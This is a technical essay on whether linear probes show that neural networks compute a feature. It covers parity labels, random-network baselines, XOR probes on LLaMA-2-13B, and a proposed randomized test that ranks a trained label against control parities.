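In a simulation of transfer, a network first trained on a target that was half quadratic and half cubic in one direction, and then only its readout was refitted to the cubic part. When the initial training used about d² or more examples, a few examples of the new task lowered the error. When it used d or fewer, the readout needed about d³ examples. The cubic was half of the original target, so this experiment alone doesn't show transfer to an unseen function, but the theorem does because it covers every polynomial of the same directions.

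*Provable Multi-Task Representation Learning by Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (Collins, Hassani and colleagues, 2023) studies networks that learn many yes-or-no tasks at once, with shared inner weights and a separate readout for each task. Every label depends on the signs of the same r projections of a Gaussian input, and the tasks can be random parities of those signs. Training makes the inner weights approximately project the input onto the r directions, with an error that shrinks as the number of tasks grows. Learning a new function of the r signs then requires adding a layer of random ReLU neurons and a linear readout. The number of neurons and examples needed does not depend on the input dimension d.

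Collins and colleagues also prove that training on one random task does not reliably find all r directions. One reason is that a random parity of r variables uses all of them with probability only 2^-r. The learned features transfer only to functions of the variables that the training labels used.

### Three conclusions a probe might support

A successful probe for a hard-for-random label y could be evidence for any of three claims:

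- The network has found the variables that y depends on.
- The layer's features hold y along with other functions of those variables.
- The network computes y in particular.

Training can find the inputs a function depends on without making the function decodable, and a function can be decodable even when the task does not require it. Ba and colleagues' small step partly finds the relevant direction, but does not make nonlinear functions of it decodable. In the four-bit example, x₁x₂x₃ can be decoded from the layer, although the task does not require the network to compute it.

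A network can also compute a function that a linear probe can't read. In *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) trained a two-layer transformer on division modulo 97, with a small nonlinear network in place of the usual linear output layer. The model reached about 95% accuracy on held-out problems, while a linear probe on the same hidden states reached about 20%. In runs where the model arranged the numbers in a circle, the linear probe succeeded too.

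Different comparisons separate the three claims:

| Claims to separate | What to compare |
|---|---|
| Finding the variables, or holding y and its relatives | A linear probe for y, and the same probe with a modest layer of random neurons in front |
| Holding y and its relatives, or computing y | The probe's score for y in this network, and in one trained on another function of the same variables |
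| Finding the variables, or computing y | The network's own answers on a task that requires y, and the correct ones |

If the linear probe fails but the version with random neurons succeeds, the layer represents the function's inputs but not the function itself. The same test is needed on the untrained network to check that the success is not due to the added neurons alone.

To compare networks, one could train a second network of the same design on x₁x₂ + x₃x₄. If x₁x₂x₃x₄ is equally decodable there, the probe's success reflects the four variables and not the training label. Comparing y with related functions inside one network is easier, and those functions are natural control labels for a practical test. But this comparison can mislead, because the activation function may make some functions easier to decode whatever the network has learned. In the fourth-power network above, x₁x₂x₃x₄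 scores 1 and x₁x₂x₃ scores 0, and training on x₁x₂x₃ could not change the second score.

### Whether finding the variables is enough

One could defend the original inference by arguing that learning which inputs matter is already learning a representation. This argument is strong for sparse parities, because only one parity uses all four relevant bits. Finding those bits also takes nearly all the examples that training needs, since the readout then has only 16 coefficients to fit.

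Random fully connected layers are symmetric across input bits, so if x₁x₂x₃x₄ is decodable after training on uniform inputs, training has almost certainly broken that symmetry in favour of these four bits. This supports a weaker form of (D), in which training could make y decodable only by making the layer favour the variables that y depends on.

The reply doesn't justify the claim that the network represents y. Four bits have 65,536 yes-or-no functions, and 16 varied neurons allow a perfect probe for each one, so a researcher who tested only y could have reported the same result for any other function. It is more accurate to say that the layer represents the four bits in a form that lets a linear readout compute any function of them.

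In deeper networks, the variables a layer depends on can be learned functions. Suppose one layer computes x₁x₂ and x₃x₄, and the next layer depends only on those two values. Probes on the next layer can then recover only three non-constant parities, x₁x₂, x₃x₄ and x₁x₂x₃x₄, so a probe for x₁x₃ fails. The probes' successes and failures show how the network grouped the bits, which can't be determined from the list of relevant inputs alone.

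## XOR probes on language models and on networks with known features

In the four-bit example, a probe could read x₁x₂x₃ from a layer that did not need to compute it. Similarly, probes on a real language model can read the XOR of two properties whose combination has no evident use.

### Unrelated properties in LLaMA-2-13B

Rohin Shah, who had worked on a Google DeepMind study of probes for truth, suggested that a language model that linearly represents two features will often also represent their XOR, even when there is no obvious reason for it to. Sam Marks ran an experiment in January 2024 to refute this, but the results confirmed it.

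Marks used 1,500 statements about the locations of cities, along with their 1,500 negations. Half of the statements began with "Alice:" and the rest with "Bob:", and each negation began with the same name as its statement. Each input therefore had three yes-or-no properties: whether it began with Alice, whether it contained "not", and whether it was true. Marks recorded the 5,120 activations of LLaMA-2-13B at layer 14 on the final token, which was always a full stop. Marks then trained a logistic regression probe on 80% of the inputs and tested it on the other 20%.

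The XOR probes had perfect or near-perfect accuracy, far above the 75% baseline for a balanced XOR. A model might well compute "contains 'not'" XOR "is true", since it gives the truth of the statement before negation, which can be used to find the truth of the whole sentence. But the probe also worked for "begins with Alice" XOR "contains 'not'", which has no such meaning. Another probe worked on random text followed by "true" or "false" and then "banana" or "shed", where the label was the XOR of the two added words.

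Marks also centered the activations of negated and unnegated statements separately. This removes the linear signal for "contains 'not'", but XORs involving that feature remained decodable, so they must have their own directions. These directions carry little variance. "Contains 'not'" aligned with the first principal component of the activations and "begins with Alice" with the third, while their XOR appeared only from about the sixth onwards.

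The result is a problem for premise (D). Few people would conclude from it that LLaMA has learned the concept "begins with Alice or contains 'not', but not both". If an untrained network can't support the same probe, then the first three premises hold but the conclusion is still wrong, at least if it means that the model computes this function in particular.

### Shuffled weights

Marks tested whether an untrained network could support the probe by shuffling the entries of every weight matrix in LLaMA along its last dimension and repeating the experiment. "Begins with Alice" and "contains 'not'" were still decodable, which is unsurprising because each token still has the same scrambled embedding wherever it occurs. Their XOR did not beat the 75% baseline, and truth was not decodable at all.

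Random-feature theory doesn't straightforwardly predict this failure. The earlier estimate for the XOR of two binary features depends on the layer's width and on each feature's share of the input variance. Marks had 5,120 activations but only 2,400 training examples, and the smaller number sets the limit. For a width of 2,400, the estimate gives, roughly:

| Variance share of each feature | R-squared for the XOR | Accuracy from the XOR signal alone |
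|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.74 | 95% |
| 1% | 0.10 | 63% |
| 0.1% | 0.001 | 51% |

The shuffled network should fail if each property accounts for 1% of the variance or less, and succeed if each accounts for 5%. Nobody seems to have measured these shares, but they could easily be small. The final token is always a full stop, so information about "Alice" and "not" reaches it only through scrambled attention, mixed with information about city and country names, which vary much more. Shuffling also preserves any extreme weights, so a few coordinates may dominate the activations.

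In a reply to Marks, another researcher reported a small experiment that fits this account. Vectors of +1s and −1s passed through ten random ReLU networks with skip connections, which add each network's input to its output. XORs of input bits were decodable when the input consisted of many copies of a shorter vector, but not when each bit appeared once. Copying raises each bit's share of the variance, for example from 0.1% to 5% when 1,000 coordinates hold 50 copies of 20 bits instead of 1,000 separate bits.

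The shuffled network therefore shows only that scrambled weights, starting from scrambled embeddings, don't produce this XOR. In the trained network, the two properties are among the strongest directions in the activations by layer 14, and generic nonlinear mixing of two strong directions easily produces their XOR. The training that made the properties strong could be enough to produce the XOR, even if nothing in training favoured it.

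### The train and test split

Some probes on the shuffled network scored well below 50%, which a sensible probe should not do on fresh data. This happened because of how Marks split a small, balanced dataset. Suppose ten statements mention India, five true and five false. If five true ones and three false ones land in the training set, the probe may learn to associate "India" with truth, but the two statements left for the test set are both false. In general, a chance pattern in the training set tends to reverse in the test set.

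The effect should be especially strong for the XOR. A statement and its negation share nearly all their words and begin with the same name, but only one contains "not", so their XOR labels are always opposite. If Marks drew the two 80% samples separately, four in five test inputs had a near-twin in the training set with the opposite label. A probe that relies on the wording gets those inputs wrong, and a probe can easily rely on it when there are more activations than training examples. The split may therefore explain part of the shuffled network's failure, but it can't explain the trained network's success, because it made that probe's task harder too.

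Marks reran the experiment, mainly to check that the scores below 50% went away. Each of the 10,000 inputs consisted of random text, a likely or unlikely next word, "true" or "false", and "banana" or "shed". The probe for "true" did worse than Marks expected, which Marks attributed to reading the activations one word after the word in question.

Other researchers had mixed results when they tried to find the XORs. One, working with an internal model and 100,000 Amazon reviews, put "Alice" or "Bob" in front of each review and probed for the XOR of the name and the review's sentiment. Probes for the name and for the sentiment were more than 90% accurate, but the accuracy of the XOR probes varied by layer and was at most 75%. The researcher reported this with low confidence. Others tested Pythia-70M, a much smaller language model, and found XOR probe accuracy above 75% only at the last layer,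 at training step 16,000. The accuracy of XOR probes may therefore depend on the model, or on using short, uniform inputs like Marks's.

### Explanations for the XORs

Shah first suggested that models compute the XOR because it is useful. If a model has separate directions for a, b and their XOR, a later layer can read any yes-or-no function of a and b linearly. Marks objected that the XOR of "true" and "banana" has no use in predicting text, so the model would have to compute XORs indiscriminately, in case some turn out to be needed. It would also have to compute XORs only of pairs, since N features have about 2^N XORs of all sizes. Shah replied that XORs of three or more features are less useful, so training would not develop them, and that XOR with "contains 'not'" might be exactly what a model needs to handle negation. Another reply argued that computing many functions and discarding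 most of them may be a good strategy, because the early layers lack the information to determine which ones later layers will need. If so, the XORs should fade in models trained to be sparse, but none of the replies tested that.

Shah also allowed for incidental causes and expected both kinds to play some part. Marks thought the shuffled network ruled out one incidental cause, generic mixing, but that control does not test mixing of features that training has already strengthened.

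A more specific version is that the model writes one feature slightly differently when the other is present. In a transformer, attention heads copy information between tokens, and each head has a fixed total of attention to distribute. A head that copies both a and b will copy less of a when b is present. Suppose the activations are

a·v_a + b·v_b + ab·δ

where a and b are 0 or 1, v_a and v_b are their usual directions, and δ is the change when both are present. If δ is not a combination of v_a and v_b, a probe can read ab from the part of δ that is perpendicular to both. It can then compute the XOR as a + b − 2ab. The model only has to depart from simple addition in a consistent way. The proponent of this idea expected small models to show some of the effect, and the weak result on Pythia-70M neither supports nor refutes that clearly.

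Marks favored a different explanation, that many useful features each happen to correlate slightly with the combination of a and b. For example, a model might have a feature for Michael Jordan, which correlates more with the first name and surname together than with either alone. A probe can add up many such weak signals. If each feature has a correlation of 0.1 with ab, beyond what a and b explain, and the features are otherwise independent, about 900 of them give an R-squared of 0.9. This explanation can't be tested on the shuffled network, because that network has no useful features. Marks was not fully convinced by it either, since it is unclear why hundreds of features should correlate with the combination of two arbitrary properties.

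### XOR as a by-product of AND

One toy model makes the incidental explanations more concrete. Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, trained a network with one hidden layer to compute the AND of every pair of its inputs, when only a few inputs are 1 at any time and there are too few neurons to give each pair its own. *Computational Superposition in a Toy Model of the U-AND Problem* describes the solution that the network tends to learn. Each neuron gives every input one of two weights, one positive and one negative, in a random-looking pattern. For any two inputs a and b, the neurons therefore fall into four groups. Ignoring the other inputs, their activations are:

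| a | b | Positive on both | Positive on a only | Positive on b only | Negative on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The four columns are linearly independent, so a readout can produce any function of a and b. With no intercept, the weights on the four groups are:

| Label | Positive on both | Positive on a only | Positive on b only | Negative on both | Length of the weight vector |
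|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a AND b | 4 | −4 | −4 | 4 | 8.0 |
| a | 4 | 2.7 | −4 | −2.7 | 6.8 |
| a XOR b | 0 | 6.7 | 6.7 | −13.3 | 16.3 |

So a network that needs only AND makes XOR decodable too. If a model has two unrelated sets of ANDs to compute, it can average out more noise by using all its neurons for both, and a probe can then decode an XOR that takes one input from each set. This would explain why probes can decode XORs of properties as unrelated as "Alice" and "not".

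The inner weights don't need training for this. With random inner weights and only the readout fitted, the loss was worse by a constant factor but the pattern of readout weights was similar. That agrees with random-feature theory, because few inputs are active at once and the noise from the rest is small. It also means the toy model, taken alone, would fail premise (A). The post offers no direct evidence that a large language model contains such a circuit.

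### How many XORs a layer can hold

The objection that XORs would use up exponentially many directions is partly right. By the counting bound, a layer of 5,120 activations can support at most 5,688 parities of independent, balanced properties at an R-squared of 0.9. That is enough for all the single features and pairwise XORs of 106 properties, or for all the XORs of any size among 12. Requiring only correct classification is less restrictive, but by Forster's theorem a layer of this width can classify all XORs without error for at most 24 properties.

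XORs of rare properties take far fewer neurons to represent, because a linear function of two bits that are rarely 1 explains most of their XOR. The remainder depends on their AND, which is almost always 0. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel et al., 2024) constructs a layer that makes the ANDs of all pairs of m features approximately readable with about m^(2/3) neurons, up to logarithmic factors. For a million features, this means on the order of 10,000 neurons for 500 billion pairs.

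In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) show that if at most k of m features are active at once, the number of neurons needed for a linear readout of all of them grows roughly like k² and only logarithmically with m. With 10 active features out of 1,000, only 45 of the pairwise ANDs are active, but 9,900 of the XORs are. Storing the ANDs and leaving the probe to compute each XOR as a + b − 2ab therefore takes far fewer neurons than storing the XORs.

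### Why probes still carry over to new data

Marks raised a second objection to XORs being everywhere. Suppose we train a probe for a on data in which b is always false. There, a and a XOR b are identical, so the probe should use the directions for both. On new data in which b is always true, the XOR signal reverses. If the two directions are equally strong, the signals cancel and accuracy falls to 50%. Real probes usually do better than that on new data.

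Shah answered that the direct signal is stronger. Let the direct signal and the XOR signal have amplitudes s_a and s_x. A probe that weights each direction by its amplitude has a margin proportional to s_a² + s_x² on the training data and s_a² − s_x² on the new data. If the XOR carries a tenth of the variance of a, the margin falls only from 1.1 to 0.9. The toy model supports this, because reading out the XOR needs a weight vector 2.4 times as long as reading out a, so a weight penalty favours a.

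Marks's data are consistent with this. A truth probe trained on statements beginning with "Alice:" worked well on those beginning with "Bob:". A truth probe trained on unnegated statements did much less well on negated ones. In the negation case, the XOR is the truth of the underlying claim, a feature that the model plausibly uses and represents strongly.

### Networks trained on an easy and a hard feature

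In a language model, nobody knows for certain which features training required. Experiments on small networks avoid this problem because the experimenter chooses the features. In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) trained networks with four hidden layers on 32-bit inputs. Half the bits carried an easy, linear feature, and the other half carried a hard feature that required an XOR. They could adjust how well each feature predicted the label.

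The networks often relied on the easy feature even when it predicted the label less accurately. They preferred it when it matched the label 80% of the time and the hard feature matched 90% of the time. A linear probe on the last hidden layer could read the easy feature fairly well even when it did not help predict the label. The probe could read the hard feature reliably only when the network was using it, and nonlinear probes did little better. Single input bits from either half could still be decoded with about 80% accuracy, so the networks kept some information about the XOR's inputs.

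This is the opposite of Marks's result. In these networks, probes did not recover XORs that the network didn't use, so a successful probe for an XOR was good evidence that the network used it. The networks were small, with 64 neurons in the last hidden layer, and were trained on one task with 256 examples. A language model has far larger layers and does far more computation, in which XORs can arise as by-products.

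Hermann and Lampinen also found that training can make a feature less decodable. They trained an image network on objects whose shape and colour both predicted the label perfectly. The network favoured colour, and shape became harder to decode from some layers than in the untrained network. The gap between trained and untrained scores can therefore be negative, and a small gap can result when training suppresses a feature and then only partly rebuilds it.

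In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained networks to report an easy feature and a hard one through separate outputs. The easy feature was the value of one input bit out of 32, and the hard one was the parity of four others. The parity is a good example of a label that is hard for random features. There are 35,960 four-bit parities on 32 bits, so by the symmetry argument an untrained layer of 256 neurons has an expected R-squared of at most 0.007. The easy feature could be decoded from the untrained network with at least 98% accuracy.

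The trained networks got both features right on every held-out input, but represented them very unequally. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) measured how much of the variance in the last hidden layer each feature explains, by predicting the activations from the label, the reverse of what a probe does. The easy feature explained over 50% of the variance and the parity about 5%. The first two principal components separated the inputs by the easy feature but barely separated them by the parity.

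The parity mattered to the network despite its small share. Lampinen and colleagues took the average difference in activations between inputs with odd and even parity and added multiples of it to the layer. This flipped the network's parity answers and, except at extreme sizes, left its answers on the easy feature unchanged. Flipping the parity answers took much smaller changes to the activations than flipping the answers on the easy feature. So this network represents the parity in the strong sense, because it computes the parity and uses the result.

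Two causes account for most of the imbalance. Networks learn the easy feature first, and features learned early get more variance. Networks can also compute a parity in several ways that are not linear transformations of each other. For example, XOR is both "a or b, but not both" and "a without b, or b without a", and these lead to different intermediate features. To allow for this, Lampinen and colleagues measured the variance explained by all the patterns of the four relevant bits, which covers every function of those bits. The imbalance remained large when the network learned both features together, but vanished when they first trained the network on the parity alone and then measured all the patterns. Much of what the layer held about those four bits was therefore not the parity itself. The same was true of the previous section's network, where fourteen relatives of the trained parity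 were decodable.

The imbalance sometimes favours the harder feature. Training with the optimiser Adam and moderate dropout, which switches off neurons at random, led to a slight bias towards the hard feature at convergence. In one experiment, image networks with skip connections favoured shape over colour, though colour was easier to learn. The XORs in LLaMA and the parity in these networks both had low variance, but the parity had a clear use and the XORs had no evident one. The share of variance is therefore a poor way to tell a computed feature from an incidental one.

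### Untrained transformers as a baseline

Later studies have compared trained and untrained transformers on exactly defined labels. Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, trained transformers to find one digit of a number N written in base B. The digit at position D is N/B^D, rounded down, modulo B. If N is 255 and B is 16, the digits at positions 0 and 1 are both 15. The trained networks answered 99.83% of held-out questions correctly.

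The formula suggests intermediate steps, and probes found all of them. The gap between a trained and an untrained network depended heavily on the step:

| Label | Best R-squared after training | Largest share of the gap to a perfect score that training closed |
|---|---|---|
| B^D | 1.00 | 98% |
| N/B^D, rounded down | 0.96 | 33% |
| The answer | 0.94 | 89% |

The quotient was already highly decodable at initialisation in the places where the probes did best. It changes fairly smoothly with N, while the final reduction modulo B makes the answer jump up and down repeatedly as N grows. The answer is the steepest of these labels for random features, so it is unsurprisingly much less decodable from an untrained network. But the network also had to output the answer, so a good probe near the output gives little evidence of how the network computed it.

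Darade and Thorat then tested whether the network used the quotient. The probes read it best at the token that gives the digit position, so Darade and Thorat replaced the values that the output tokens read from that token with the corresponding values from another question. If the other question differed only in N or only in B, the answer never changed. If it differed only in D, the network gave the other question's answer 99.84% of the time. The output tokens therefore used only the digit position from that token, although a probe could read the quotient there. Other routes in the network might still carry a quotient, but a search for the connections that mattered found mostly separate paths for N, B and D that met at the output.

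*The Long Delay to Arithmetic Generalization* (Gomezjurado Gonzalez, 2026) reports a similar divide in transformers trained on one step of the Collatz map, which halves an even number n and turns an odd one into 3n + 1. The networks read n as a string of digits. Probes for remainders such as n mod 8 did as well on a random encoder, and on the raw digits, as on a trained encoder. In base 8, that remainder is the last digit. The first digit of the result, however, can depend on a carry that travels across several digits. Probes for that digit did well on the trained encoder after a few hundred examples, but did worse on the random encoder at every sample size tested.

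The trained encoder's advantage also depended on how much data the decoder was trained on. With 1,000 training numbers, a new decoder reached 96% accuracy on the frozen trained encoder and 27% on a frozen random one. With 50,000, decoders on both encoders reached the same final accuracy. The decoder is itself a transformer, so with enough examples it can compute much of the answer on its own, which violates premise (C).

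Many labels that researchers care about show little or no gap between trained and untrained networks. *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) compared trained and untrained versions of a network that designs molecules, using 32,054 molecules. The untrained version scored within 0.036 of the trained one on every chemical property tested. On drug-likeness, the untrained version scored 0.581 and the trained one scored 0.586.

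The parity of a whole string is at the other extreme. *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (2026) measured sensitivity, the number of positions where changing one symbol changes the network's output. For parity, every position counts toward it. Transformers with random weights almost always had a sensitivity near zero, under four ways of drawing the weights. Transformers trained on parity also failed to reach the right sensitivity. This label is therefore hard for random networks but, like the parity of all the bits under Gaussian weights, not a useful probe target.

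This bias towards insensitive functions is a weak explanation for the failure of Marks's shuffled network, because the XOR of two properties has a sensitivity of only 2, however long the sentence is. The bias also concerns the network's output, and a probe can pick up a small component of the activations that barely affects the output.

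## Designing a probe test with labels that random features cannot fit

Nobody knows which XORs LLaMA's training required. But an experimenter who trains the network can choose the label, and if they choose it at random, they can easily calculate the chance of a misleading probe result. The test described here uses 100 uniform input bits, a four-bit parity as the label and one layer of 4,096 ReLU neurons. It is a proposal based on published results, not an established protocol.

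1. Draw 1,000 different four-bit parities at random from the 3,921,225 possible ones, then draw one of the 1,000 as the training label. The other 999 are controls.
2. Fit a probe for the label on several untrained copies of the network, using the same inputs. If these probes succeed, stop, because the label is not hard.
3. Train the network on the label.
4. Fit probes on the trained layer for the label, the 999 controls, and the 14 other parities of the label's four bits.
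5. Report R-squared and accuracy on fresh inputs, along with the label's rank among the 1,000.

Step 4 costs little more than a single probe, because ridge regression can reuse one matrix inversion for all 1,014 labels.

### Untrained copies

By the counting bound, a probe on an untrained layer of this width should have an R-squared close to 0 on the drawn parity. Probing the untrained copies tests whether this holds for the actual inputs and initialisation code. If every bit were +1 on 90% of inputs, for example, the probe would do well on the untrained copies too.

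A probe test needs more than one untrained copy of the model as a baseline, because scores vary with the random initialization. *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026) compares pretrained models of brain recordings with untrained versions. Probe scores for two random initializations of the same model differed by 0.030 on average, and in one case by 0.115. On one task, pretraining raised the scores of five of the six models by 0.032 to 0.065, which is hard to tell from the difference between two random initializations.

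*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* uses a significance test to compare a trained network with B untrained copies. The p-value is the number of copies that score at least as well as the trained network, plus 1, divided by B + 1. The smallest possible p-value is therefore 0.048 with 20 copies and 0.0099 with 100. In one experiment with the language model BERT, probes for the sentiment of film reviews beat guessing at every layer, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from 100 untrained copies. The paper suggests that a target that a linear probe cannot decode from the tokens would make a useful contrast. A four-bit parity is one such target.

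### Training the network

Training should take about a million examples by the d^(k−1) estimate. The guarantee for sign-based gradient descent in *Matching the Statistical Query Lower Bound for k-Sparse Parity Problems* (2024) also requires a width of at least a constant times 5^k, and 5^k is 625 for four bits. A width of 4,096 leaves some room for the unknown constant. The estimate of a million examples also omits constant factors, so a pilot run would be sensible.

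*Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning* (Edelman, Goel et al., 2023) shows that a wider network can learn from fewer examples. Neurons start with different random weights, so a wider layer is more likely to contain a few neurons that can find the relevant bits from little data. The effect is stronger if each neuron starts with only a few nonzero weights.

This sparse initialization also helps with premise (A). A neuron with two nonzero weights computes a function of two bits. No such function contains a product of four bits, so every readout of the untrained layer has an R-squared of exactly 0 on every four-bit parity.

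*Two Speeds of Learning* describes a related experiment with the parity of 3 unknown bits out of 40, comparing the network's accuracy with that of a regularised probe on the last hidden layer. The layer improved gradually while the network still failed on held-out inputs, because the output weights had adapted to the training examples first. A probe may therefore predict the label correctly before the network does, which is a reason to run the test at several points during training.

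### Why the lottery makes the ranking valid

Suppose the trained network does not depend on which of the 1,000 parities the lottery picked as the label. Then each parity's score on the network does not depend on the pick either. Every parity was equally likely to be picked, so the label has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of ranking first and at most a 1 in 100 chance of ranking in the top ten.

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) prove this in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* for a different problem, that of showing that a company trained a model on someone's text. For example, a news publisher could add a random nine-digit number to each article, then rank all possible numbers by how well the model predicts them and check where the added number falls.

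The argument makes no assumptions about the inputs, the architecture or random features. If a convolutional network's filters cover five neighbouring bits, an experimenter who picked x₁x₂x₃x₄ by hand might get a high score from the untrained network. But only 385 of the four-bit parities fit inside such a window, so the lottery picks one about once in 10,000 draws, and the controls are just as likely to include one.

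Easy parities make the test less sensitive. If 50 of the 999 controls had perfect scores, the label could at best tie with them, so the p-value could not fall below about 0.05 however well the network had learned.

The ranking is also valid only if the experimenter treats the label and the controls alike. If the label's reported score is its best over several layers or checkpoints, each control's score should be its best over the same ones. Runs in which the network failed to learn have to stay in the results, because dropping them biases the comparison toward the label.

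### What the ranking leaves out

A label can rank first even if the layer hardly represents it. With 10,000 fresh inputs, a useless probe's accuracy has a mean of 50% and a standard deviation of about half a percentage point, so the best of 999 useless probes would score about 51.6%. A label that a probe predicts with 53% accuracy would probably rank first.

R-squared measures the size of the effect and can also rule out lazy training. This network's tangent features can reach an average R-squared of at most 0.11 on four-bit parities, so a lazily trained network has at most a 12% chance of reaching 0.9 on its drawn label. If training were lazy, the chance that five independent runs all reach 0.9 would be at most 0.002%.

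Probing for the 14 other parities of the same four bits shows whether the layer represents the label in particular or functions of those bits in general. These parities have to be excluded from the ranking because the lottery did not pick them. Some are also easy to probe, such as the four single bits, which would outrank the label even in an untrained network.

The random controls provide little evidence about parities that share most of their bits with the label. About 846 of the 999 will share no bits with it, 146 will share one, and seven will share two. Only 384 of the 3.9 million parities share three bits with it, so the experimenter should add a few of these by hand. If x₁x₂x₃x₅ is decodable after training on x₁x₂x₃x₄, the layer depends on more than the four relevant bits.

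### What the probe can do by itself

Premise (C) says that the probe did not compute the label itself. A linear probe on 4,096 activations has 4,097 adjustable numbers, counting the intercept, so it can fit any labels on up to 4,097 training inputs, including coin flips. If the activations behave like Gaussian variables and the label has nothing to do with them, ordinary least squares gives:

| Training inputs | R-squared on the training inputs | R-squared on held-out inputs |
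|---|---|---|
| 8,192 | 0.50 | −1.0 |
| 40,960 | 0.10 | −0.11 |
| 409,600 | 0.01 | −0.01 |

A well-chosen weight penalty brings the held-out score back to about 0, so held-out inputs are enough to detect a linear probe that has only memorised its training labels. Fresh inputs of 100 random bits almost certainly don't appear in the training set, but near-duplicate texts can end up in both the training and held-out sets, as Marks's negated statements did.

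Another problem is that a probe with its own hidden layer can learn the parity from the bits, just as the network did. The usual safeguard is a control task with arbitrary labels. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, a linear probe was 97.2% accurate at tagging parts of speech and 71.2% accurate on the control task. A probe with 1,000 hidden neurons scored 97.3% and 92.8% on the same tasks. Cutting the hidden layer to ten neurons lowered the control score to 80.6% and barely changed the part-of-speech score. Dropout, the most popular way to restrain probes, did not reliably help.

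These control tasks measure memorisation, but with a parity the danger is that the probe computes the answer itself. A nonlinear probe that ignored what the network has learned and computed the parity from the input bits would score 100% on the parity and 50% on coin-flip labels, which is the best possible selectivity. That score would not show that the representation genuinely encodes the parity, although the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) treats high selectivity as a sign of such encoding.

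*Reasoning Theater* (2026) draws a similar inference. A probe that learns which tokens to attend to predicted the final answers of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 with 88% accuracy, compared with 32% for a linear probe. Because the same kind of probe did no better than chance with random labels, the paper concludes that the probe reads out information instead of doing extra computation. The control rules out memorisation but not computation by the probe, because random labels follow no rule that a probe could compute.

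A better control keeps the structure that a probe might exploit. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to separate "recovering" from "failed" hidden states from a model's written reasoning. A probe could do well just by recognising how far into the reasoning a state occurs. One control therefore shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, preserving each position's success rate. All 50 probes beat this control.

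For a parity, the matching controls are other four-bit parities. If a nonlinear probe can compute such parities itself, it will also do well on the 999 controls, and the target label will no longer score higher than they do. The ranking is therefore valid for any probe, though results from a linear probe are easier to interpret.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) questions the goal of selectivity, which penalises probes for memorising, and recommends more complex probes. That makes sense for measuring how much information a layer contains, but it would not help here. The raw bits already determine every parity, so a strong enough probe succeeds before the network has had any training. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports another weakness of selectivity. Accuracy on a control task dropped substantially when a random model replaced the trained one, so the control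 score depends on the network as well as the probe.

### Why the test is harder on a pretrained model

When a researcher probes a pretrained model, the label is not chosen at random. Someone who probes for the XOR of two text properties chose that XOR for a reason, and any controls chosen afterwards may differ from it in ways that affect their scores. Zhang and Zhao (2022), in *What is a randomization test?*, call a test that reshuffles something nobody randomised a quasi-randomization test. The arithmetic is the same as in a randomization test, but the result is valid only if the label and the controls are interchangeable.

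One example is a hospital trial in Australia that withdrew weekend services from six wards in random order. Reshuffling that order gave a p-value of 0.083 for the simple difference in length of stay. Six other tests reshuffled wards or months of admission, either instead of the order or along with it, and gave p-values of 0.003 or less. But the wards had different specialties, so they were not interchangeable.

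Fine-tuning lets a researcher choose the probe target at random. With 20 yes-or-no properties of a prompt, there are 190 pairs. The researcher could draw one pair, fine-tune the model to report its XOR, and rank the probe's result for that XOR among the results for all 190. The smallest possible p-value is 1/190, or about 0.005. This would test the effect of fine-tuning, not of pretraining.

A probe may also be able to predict the label from simpler features. Text properties are rarely balanced or independent, so a linear function of them may predict much of their XOR. The token embeddings may also already encode the label. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports that in Pythia-160M, a small language model, a probe predicted the coordinates of places from the embeddings alone with an R-squared of about 0.45. After the embeddings had passed through randomised layers, the R-squared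 was still about 0.38.

A probe's failure is also hard to interpret. Lee and colleagues list features that language models store nonlinearly, such as the days of the week, which lie on a circle. They argue that a claim about linear representation is only well defined for a particular model, layer, feature definition and dataset. A probe can also miss what training achieved. In *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery*, probes scored nearly the same on the trained and untrained networks, although only the trained one can design high-scoring molecules.

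### How much of the layer the label occupies

Kutluozen and colleagues propose three measures that ask for more than decodability, and researchers can apply them to pretrained models too:

- Reverse predictivity is the share of the layer's total variance that a linear function of the labels explains.
- Spectral concentration measures how well the labels explain the layer's leading principal components. It first rescales these components to equal variance, then averages over as many components as there are independent labels.
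- Transfer is how well a probe fitted under one condition works under another, such as a different drawing style.

In a simulation used to test the measures, the labels were two random numbers. A fixed random layer of 256 cosines scrambled these numbers, and its output was fed to a ReLU network. When the network's weights were random, the ordinary probe's R-squared was close to 1 at widths of about 100 and above, but reverse predictivity levelled off near 0.2. Networks of width 1,024 trained to output the two numbers had a reverse predictivity of 0.99 with weight decay and 0.78 without it. The ordinary probe's R-squared was 1.000 in both cases.

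Their explanation is that reading a label from a low-variance direction requires large readout weights, so weight decay pushes the labels into high-variance directions. At the same width, the other two measures differed less between the random and trained networks. The random network scored 0.71 on spectral concentration and 0.89 on transfer, and the network trained with weight decay scored 1.00 on both.

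For r independent labels, the ceiling on reverse predictivity is the share of the layer's variance in its r largest principal components. On drawn scenes, the image network DINOv3 reached 35% of its ceiling and an untrained copy reached 5%. Across the pretrained networks and datasets where the comparison was clear, the best result was 53%.

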